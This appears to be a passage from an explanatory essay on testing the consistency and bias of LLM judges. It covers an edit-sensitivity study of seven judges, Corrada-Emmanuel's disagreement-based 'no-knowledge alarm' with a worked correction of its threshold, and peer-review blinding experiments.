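Most consistency checks test only whether a verdict stays the same, but *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, published in August 2026, also used edits that should change it. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits kept the meaning and changed only the register, word order or formatting. Others broadened the claim, for instance by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", or made it more certain by deleting words like "may".

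Three annotators, who did not know which version was the original, checked 288 edits meant to make a claim broader or stronger. The researchers used only the 246 that a majority of the annotators confirmed. The table gives results for four of the seven judges and the average for all seven.

| Judge | Kept its verdict when the meaning stayed the same | Changed its verdict when the meaning changed |
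|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| **Average of seven** | **0.945** | **0.319** |

Llama 4 Scout was among the steadiest judges because it hardly responded to any changes. Ranking by the middle column alone would put it above Claude Haiku 4.5, which detected changes in meaning much more often but still missed more than 40% of them.

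All seven judges responded less often to edits that made a claim more certain than to edits that made it broader. On average, they responded to 26.2 percent of the first kind and 38.3 percent of the second. Deleting a hedge such as "may" was the hardest change to detect, with a response rate of 21.0 percent.

The gap between 0.945 and 0.319 depends partly on where the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-off so that the judge's verdict stayed the same on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. With a different cut-off, the judges could have caught more real changes but raised more false alarms. The judges were also small or inexpensive models, so the best current models may do better.

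### Alarms without an answer key

Disagreement between two judges also reveals error. If each answer has one correct pass-or-fail verdict, one of the judges must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. In the test of OpenAI's Model Spec described earlier, Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed on 32.5 percent of the answers, so at least one of the two had an error rate of 16 percent or more.

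*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm sounds if no possible answer key would give every judge at least that accuracy. The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, each with three possible verdicts.

| | Chose A | Chose B | Chose tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
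| Grader 2 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

One grader is GPT-4, and the other is the majority vote of the researchers who created MT-Bench. The paper's tables label GPT-4 as Grader 1, but part of its text reverses the labels. An item-by-item list in a follow-up paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), supports the reversed labels, with GPT-4 as Grader 2. The counting works the same way with either labeling.

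Suppose each grader is right on more than two thirds of the items whose correct label is A, and likewise for B and tie. Grader 2 chose A only 4 times, so it got at most 4 A items right, and there can be at most 5 A items. Grader 1 chose B 10 times, so there can be at most 14 B items. Grader 2 chose tie 3 times, so there can be at most 4 ties. That makes at most 23 items, but the test has 25. So for at least one label, at least one grader is right on no more than two thirds of the items.

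The paper wrongly claims that the alarm would also sound if the requirement were more than 50 percent. Both graders could pass if the answer key had 7 A's, 13 B's and 5 ties.

| Possible answer key | A (7 items) | B (13 items) | Tie (5 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 correct | 5 (71%) | 10 (77%) | 5 (100%) |
| Grader 2 correct | 4 (57%) | 13 (100%) | 3 (60%) |

This key also fits the paper's count of how often each combination of verdicts occurred, so the claim still fails when the graders' verdicts are compared item by item. The key also disproves the follow-up's statement that any requirement above 46 percent would trigger the alarm. For these counts, the alarm should trigger only when the requirement is above two thirds, because a key with 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties would let both graders get at least two thirds right on every label. The mistake matters because Corrada-Emmanuel presents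 the alarm as having no false positives, yet with a 50 percent requirement it could flag two graders who had both met it.

Both graders did fall below 50 percent when checked against human experts' votes, which gave an answer key of 4 A's, 14 B's and 7 ties. Grader 1 was right on only 1 of the 4 A's, and Grader 2 on only 1 of the 7 ties. Finding this out required the experts' labels, because the counts alone could not prove it.

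If the two graders had agreed on all 25 items, the alarm would not have gone off at any threshold, because an answer key identical to their verdicts would make both of them perfect. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges this limit. The limit is serious for judges that learned the same standard, since the more mistakes they share, the fewer disagreements there are to trigger the alarm. The alarm can also go off when no judge has made a mistake, because some questions may have no single correct answer.

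### Naming a shared bias in advance

A consistency check can reveal a common bias if the tester decides beforehand what should not affect the verdict, and then changes only that. In the five-part model of a score, the true quality stays the same, so

**score after the change − score before = change in bias + noise**

If every judge in a panel adds half a point for a longer answer, padding an answer without improving it will raise its score from all of them. An error that is the same for every answer would cancel out when the answers' scores are compared.

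In a 2017 peer review experiment, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin applied this idea to human evaluators. They randomly divided the reviewers for WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, into two equal groups, one that could see the authors' names (single-blind) and one that could not (double-blind). Each paper had two reviewers from each group. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) report in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the experiment found single-blind review favoured papers by famous authors and by researchers from top universities and top companies. WSDM switched entirely to double-blind review in 2018.

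The reviewers all came from one pool, so they may well have shared a bias towards famous authors. At NeurIPS, such a bias would have affected both committees alike, but at WSDM only one group saw the authors' names, so the bias could produce a difference between the groups.

The experiment did not detect a bias against papers by women, although a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, did.

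Stelmakh and colleagues accept the idea of the experiment but criticise its statistics. Tomkins and colleagues used the average double-blind score to estimate each paper's true quality, then tested whether authorship still influenced the single-blind reviewers. The double-blind scores were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.37 between reviewers. If famous authors write better papers on average, this noise can make fair reviewers look biased.

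For example, suppose papers by famous authors have an average quality of 7 and other papers have an average of 5. Within each group, quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the double-blind scores has the same standard deviation. Among papers with a double-blind score of 6, those by famous authors were mostly unlucky and have an average quality of 6.5, while the others were mostly lucky and have an average of 5.5. A fair single-blind reviewer would score the famous authors' papers a point higher on average, and in the test this difference would look like an effect of fame.

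Stelmakh and colleagues found that, under plausible conditions, the test could report a nonexistent bias at least half the time, although the intended rate was 5 percent. Reviewers' choice of papers could also distort the comparison. At many conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want, and those who can see the names may bid differently, so the two groups could differ in more than what they know about the authors. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the reported biases were absent. They propose a different way to assign reviewers, along with tests that compare the two groups' reviews directly, without treating one group's scores as the truth.

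Even a perfect version of the experiment would detect only the bias it was designed to find. The tester also has to justify why the feature shouldn't matter. Someone who thinks an author's past work is good evidence of careful experiments might not call the reviewers' preference a bias.

Length is an obvious feature to test in LLM judges, and the evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges. Jahan and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Neither study padded an answer to see whether the verdict changed.

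*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tried to pad sentences without changing their claims and found it difficult. The model that wrote the padding added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound more certain. In 67.4 percent of the first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9 percent, but one annotator still often thought that added description changed a claim, while the other two almost never did. The final test left out padding, so the judges' steadiness score of 0.945 does not cover changes in length.
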